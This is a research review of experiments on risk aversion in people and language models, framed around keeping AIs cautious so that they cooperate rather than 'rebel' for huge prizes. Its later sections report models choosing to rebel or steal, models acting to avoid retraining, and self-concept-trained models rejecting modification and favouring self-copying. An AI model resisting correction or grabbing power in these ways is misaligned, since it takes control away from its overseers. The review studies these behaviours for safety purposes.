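Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted rules like this to choose for them between lotteries they hadn't yet seen, with prizes of up to $30. On average, about 85% accepted each of six standard rules, while about 10% accepted rules that required the opposite. The participants then made their own choices, and those who had accepted a rule broke it at least as often as those who hadn't. Of the people who wanted to follow independence, 75% broke it at least once.

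When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants these conflicts, the participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In 37% they did neither, keeping choices that broke the rule while still wanting the rule to choose for them. Fatigue probably explains some of these cases, since participants tended to leave more conflicts unresolved towards the end.

Accepting a rule is the nearest thing in these experiments to self-modification, because the participant lets it override their later judgment. But the rule would determine at most one choice, for a small prize, and wouldn't change the participant's tastes. None of the rules required a particular attitude to risk, and Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their experiment can't show whether revision makes people more or less cautious. A more informative experiment would offer people the rule "always take the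 option with the higher expected value" and count how many still wanted it after it had cost them a sure $40.

### Whether people see a mistake

The case for calling these violations mistakes has since become weaker. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data so that people with many conflicts no longer counted for more than people with few. They found that participants were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. One forbids circular preferences, and the other says that taking away an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. Their new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, though the effect was smaller. Participants corrected an average of 21% of their conflicts with the rule, compared with 7% for its opposite.

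In an online experiment that Nielsen and Rehbeck ran with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite just as often. Much of the apparent respect for independence could therefore be people's willingness to follow whatever rule is on the screen. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may also fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules, even when someone points them out.

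Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the standard ones look too attractive. They left out the opposites and used choices in which people might have a reason to break a rule. In one of them, a random draw decided which column would pay out:

| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
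| First option | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second option | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first stochastically dominates the second. Anyone who cares only about how much money they get should choose the first, whether their utility is linear or concave. But if the last column comes up, a person who chose the first option gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. Someone who badly wants to avoid that regret might choose the second.

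In an experiment by Herweg and colleagues, 237 people in Bonn each made two choices in which one option stochastically dominated the other, and 52% chose the dominated option at least once. Across all four rules in the experiment, about a quarter of the results were violations that the researchers could clearly classify. In 70% of these, the person kept breaking the rule and didn't want it to choose for them, which the researchers count as intentional. In the other 30%, the person corrected their choices and endorsed the rule. For stochastic dominance alone, the split was about even.

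The 70% figure may be too high, because someone who never understood a rule would also reject it and keep their choices. The experiment also used gambles likely to provoke regret. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that people generally regard breaking the axioms as an error.

The arguments people hear also matter. In the 1960s, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed the axioms with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices conformed to them either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he might have steered the executives. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants written arguments for and against the independence axiom. According to a review by Benjamin and colleagues, participants rated the argument against independence as more convincing, even in a problem where most had obeyed the axiom. According to Bayle and colleagues,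 two much larger recent experiments confirmed that people still violate independence after reading arguments for it. An agent that let someone else choose its reading might end up with that person's view of risk.

### Small stakes and other sources of caution

If people turn down gambles because of regret, their caution isn't due to diminishing returns, so whether it persists tells us little about whether diminishing returns would. Small prizes make this problem worse. Someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility values a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing at $49.98. If this person takes a sure $40 instead, the curvature of their utility function can't be the reason. Benjamin and colleagues used large hypothetical sums partly because choices about small ones mainly reflect *loss aversion*, a tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The only choices we have about sums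 large enough to show much curvature are therefore hypothetical.

Loss aversion may also explain why people refuse a single gamble but accept a series of them, as Samuelson's lunch colleague did. *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (Redelmeier and Tversky, 1992) found that people were more willing to accept a favorable gamble as part of a series than on its own. *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1999) found that many people who refused a series would accept it once they saw the probabilities of the possible totals. It also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks after seeing long-run returns than after seeing one-year returns.

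To see how this could happen without a change of taste, take someone who gives each lost dollar two and a half times the weight of a dollar gained. For this person, one of Samuelson's bets, which wins $200 or loses $100, is worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25

so they refuse it. If they judge two bets separately, the pair is worth −50. But if they look only at the total, they have a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200, which is worth

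¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25

so they accept. Losses still count two and a half times as much as gains, but a loss on one bet no longer counts if a win on the other makes up for it.

Seeing the totals may correct a mistake, and so make a more reflective agent bolder, if the agent was worrying about individual losses that would soon cancel out. But the CARA agent already evaluates the totals, and it still refuses a hundred of Samuelson's bets because of the tiny chance of a large overall loss. That chance would be almost too small to see on a chart of the possible totals, so a person might accept the bets after looking at the chart because they overlooked the outcomes that matter most to the CARA agent.

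## Experiments on language models

Researchers can train a language model to have a particular attitude to risk, which they can't do with student subjects. They can then raise the stakes, or have the model reason for longer, and see whether the attitude changes. Unlike the agents in the theorems, the models in these experiments couldn't rewrite their own utility functions, and it isn't clear that they have any. But the results show what sort of caution training produces and how easily that caution changes.

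### Caution learned from small gambles

Forethought's proposal needs AIs that are cautious about enormous prizes, but developers can only afford to train them on small ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution about small prizes carries over. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to choose between gambles for up to $100 as a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would. Then they raised the stakes by as much as 98 orders of magnitude. In these new choices, a "Cooperate" option offered a better chance of a smaller prize, and a "Rebel" option a worse chance of a far larger one. (A note told the model to treat the absurd dollar figures as standing for vast quantities of resources, because models otherwise objected that the figures made no sense.)

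| Method | How it works | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but 300 of the questions have two or three equally good options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from 600 pairs of answers to prefer the CARA choice to the linear one | 52% |
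| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activations while it runs | 39% |

Any prize above a few thousand dollars gives the CARA agent nearly its maximum utility, so at these stakes it should nearly always choose the likelier prize. An agent with square-root utility would make many of the same choices in training, such as taking $40 over a coin flip for $100, but it would rebel for a large enough prize. The small gambles in training therefore didn't settle how the model would behave at high stakes, but after the better kinds of training it usually behaved like the CARA agent.

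The model may not have acquired anything like a utility function, though. A rule of thumb such as "take the more likely prize" would usually give the same answers as a utility function when all the prizes are huge, and the model might have no reason to keep such a rule if it could modify itself.

A 70% rate is also far from safe. If an AI had a 30% chance of rebelling at each opportunity, independent of the others, it would have about a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten opportunities. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. They say that making the caution reliable is an open problem.

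### Caution as part of a character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach the same preferences without showing the models any menus of gambles with numerical probabilities. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character that included the CARA formula and α = 0.01. The model being trained then answered open-ended questions about decisions. The researchers computed how likely a frozen copy of the same model, with the description in its prompt, would have been to write each answer. They trained the first model towards the copy's probabilities, so that it behaved more as if the description were always in its prompt.

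On Zhang and colleagues' test, two Gemma models ended up almost as cautious as the copies that could see the description, while two Qwen models improved much less. The Qwen models did better when the test format changed, for example when the decision was hidden inside a longer task or when words like "likely" replaced numbers. In those formats, the best character-trained versions made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on worked gambles. With Gemma, training on gambles worked at least as well as character training.

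When the models had to divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu of options, those trained on gambles often lost their caution and put the whole budget into the risky option, though they still formatted their answers as they had in training. Before asking whether an AI would preserve its diminishing returns through reflection, developers would need to check that rewording the question doesn't remove them.

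The largest character-trained model, Gemma-4-31B, had the opposite problem. On questions close to the point of indifference, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. Forethought explains why too much caution is dangerous. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, it cooperates. With α = 0.1, which makes it more cautious, it values cooperating at 0.51 and stealing at 0.63, so it steals.

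Dhoot and colleagues found that statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than instructions about what to do in particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards on a questionnaire. This could matter for self-modification, because a sufficiently impatient agent would have little reason to protect its caution, though the questionnaire doesn't show that these models are that impatient.

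Developers may also be able to choose how cautious a model is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned an open model to several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investment portfolios closely matched the targets. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest also made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk.

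### Whether reasoning makes models risk-neutral

*Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before they answer, while *conversational models* mostly answer directly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models of both kinds a series of choices between gambles. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. For the conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Some of the open models came in matched pairs, such as two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and these also split between the two groups. Ge and colleagues concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was probably the main cause of the difference.

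*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning switched on, changed abruptly from choosing a sure sum to choosing a gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. A utility function of the form w^ρ, fitted to the model's choices, had ρ close to 1, which makes it nearly linear.

This looks like evidence that thinking removes diminishing returns. But when Ge and colleagues fitted curves to their own data, the two kinds of model differed mainly in how consistently they chose:

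| | Type | Exponent (1 is linear) | Consistency over gains (maximum 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | reasoning | 0.87 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.86 | 832 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.81 | 815 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | conversational | 0.89 | 221 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | conversational | 0.86 | 181 |
| GPT-4.1 | conversational | 0.79 | 205 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | conversational | 0.93 | 27 |
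| People | | 0.87 | 96 |

A curve with an exponent of 0.87 is only mildly concave. On its own, it would make the coin flip for $100 worth about $45 to an agent with no other money. By these estimates, reasoning makes choices less random but leaves the curve mostly unchanged, as happened when Cornell students revised their retirement choices. The estimates are rough because the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles. A model that always takes the higher expected payoff can still get an exponent below 1 if none of the choices is close enough to distinguish it from a mildly risk-averse model.

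*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend across generations of OpenAI models. The models chose between various sure amounts and a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 treated the flip as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29, and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens. The early models were closer to risk neutrality when they had to explain their thinking before answering.

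To check whether the older models were simply worse at arithmetic, Mikaelson and colleagues had two other AI models classify the explanations behind more than 13,000 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Most models, old and new, had worked out the expected values in at least 93% of these cases, and their figures were rarely wrong. The older models more often put the details of the situation ahead of the expected values. Among replies that picked the higher expected value, the share that ignored the situation altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

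The newer models seem to have become risk-neutral because they average the dollar amounts without first converting them into utility, which leaves out diminishing returns. This is a sensible way to answer a maths question, and training on maths questions would encourage it. But it isn't the kind of reflection that might lead an agent to conclude that its preference for the $40 was a mistake.

Claude Opus 5 considers more and is also more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues asked it to choose between a safe fund and a risky one for teachers' pensions. It calculated that the risky fund would earn more on average, but chose the safe one because a shortfall would hurt retirees who couldn't recover from it, while a surplus would help them only a little. This is derived utility over resources, since a dollar is worth less once the fund can pay the pensions it owes.

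In another scenario, Opus 5 could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, given a similar choice, calculated that the gamble offered 45 on average and took it. Opus 5's answer looks like extreme risk aversion, but if it has no wish for more independence, its choice tells us nothing about diminishing returns. (As Mikaelson and colleagues note, a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice.)

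### Larger stakes, other people and frightened models

Even models that are risk-neutral about small sums may not be about large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with an even chance of paying 50% or 150% of some average amount, and measured how far below that average each model valued them. The last three rows show what the utility functions from earlier examples would give, for agents with no other money:

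| | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of the average | within 4% of the average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% below | about 8% below |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% below | about 15% below |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% below | about 24% below |
| Square-root utility | 6.7% below | 6.7% below |
| Logarithmic utility | 13.4% below | 13.4% below |
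| CARA, α = 0.01 | 1.2% below | 50% below |

All four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, though they were free to reason as they normally do. People often behave this way too, so the models may be imitating human data, or their safety training may have taught them to be careful when stakes are high. Either way, they behave very differently from the CARA agent, which would swap the $10 million gamble for $5,000,070. Qwen3-8B's indifference to the stakes also fits its 2% rate of cooperation before training.

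Some models also change their choices depending on who will receive the winnings. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 valued the 20-token coin flip at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person. It may have been predicting what a person would want. An experimenter who doesn't say who will receive the winnings may therefore be measuring the model's prediction of its user's preferences.

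The subject of a choice also affects how risk-averse models are. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between portfolios by answering with a single token (roughly a word), which left no room to reason, and all twelve were risk-averse. The lack of reasoning may not explain this, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse about the pension fund in Mikaelson and colleagues' study, and about almost nothing else. Models' training data probably includes a lot of advice about investing prudently, which may explain the pattern.

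A prompt can change a model's choices more than reasoning does. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel mildly afraid, it never gambled. In one example, the model reasons that expected value favors the gamble, then turns it down because the user wants it to show fear. Someone who saw only the choices might think the model had acquired a sharply concave utility function. Even the order of the options affected Claude Opus 5.5, which often refused to answer. In the scenario about independence, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the prompt described the sure option first.

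A model's utility function can also look concave when it is inferred without gambles. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) inferred models' utilities from choices between pairs of outcomes, and found that a logarithmic curve often fitted very well for quantities of goods such as human lives. But the method infers a larger difference in utility when a model picks one outcome over the other more consistently. A model that picks 20 lives over 10 as reliably as it picks 2,000 over 1,000 will therefore be assigned a logarithmic curve, even if it would maximise the expected number of lives in a gamble.

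### How models respond to changes in their values

Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to test whether models prefer to keep their values. For each pair of outcomes, they described a future in which the model's preference between the two had reversed, and measured how the model ranked that future against other outcomes. The larger the model, the lower it tended to rank reversals between outcomes that it valued very differently.

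The argument for goal preservation predicts this pattern, because an agent should resist an edit more strongly when it expects to lose more from it. But reversing an agent's preference is a more drastic change than making its utility linear in money, since an agent with linear utility still prefers more money to less. Mazeika and colleagues also caution that these are only preferences between described futures, and don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024, and later ones by others, have found that some models do act to avoid retraining.

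A model may object to changes for reasons that have little to do with its goals. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) used fine-tuning to give models new descriptions of themselves. Some of these models then rejected modifications to themselves, and approved of copying themselves, more often than the original models did. A self-description could produce self-protective answers even if it mentioned no preferences or goals. Gandhi refuses the pill because of what he would do after taking it, but these models may have learned only that someone with a definite identity usually defends that identity.

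If so, a model that has learned to say "I am risk-averse" might defend its caution as part of who it is, whether or not it expects to lose anything by changing. That could help developers who want the caution to last, but it would be a problem if they had set α wrongly and needed to correct it. Neither this experiment nor Dhoot and colleagues' tested this. The models with new self-descriptions had no access to their own weights or to any tools, so they could only state their views.

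The closest experiment to self-modification is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), in which six models repeatedly revised their own prompts, in 54 runs in total. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the stated values in most of each model's runs. These values were present from the first prompt a model adopted, and in some runs they lasted through more than 100 changes. But there may have been little pressure on them to change. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary of values through more than 100 revisions, and a judge who didn't know which version was which couldn't tell its revised prompts from the earlier ones. The experiment recorded what the models said they valued, but didn't test whether they acted on it.

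A similar experiment could test diminishing returns directly. Half the runs would start with a prompt describing a CARA agent, and half with a prompt describing a linear agent. If models preserve whatever goals they start with, both descriptions should stay the same. If reflection favors linear utility, the CARA prompts should drift towards it while the linear prompts stay the same. Even that drift would not be conclusive, because a model that tends to average dollars might rewrite a CARA prompt without considering whether diminishing returns were reasonable.

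A model can also stop pursuing a goal without editing itself. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which AI agents received a goal in their instructions and then worked on long tasks that pulled them towards other goals. All the agents drifted to some extent, but some much less than others. This seems to be partly because models increasingly repeat earlier patterns as the record of a task gets longer. A cautious model that had accepted hundreds of small, favorable gambles might therefore accept a huge one that it would have refused at the start. A realistic agent of the kind in the theorems wouldn't make this mistake.
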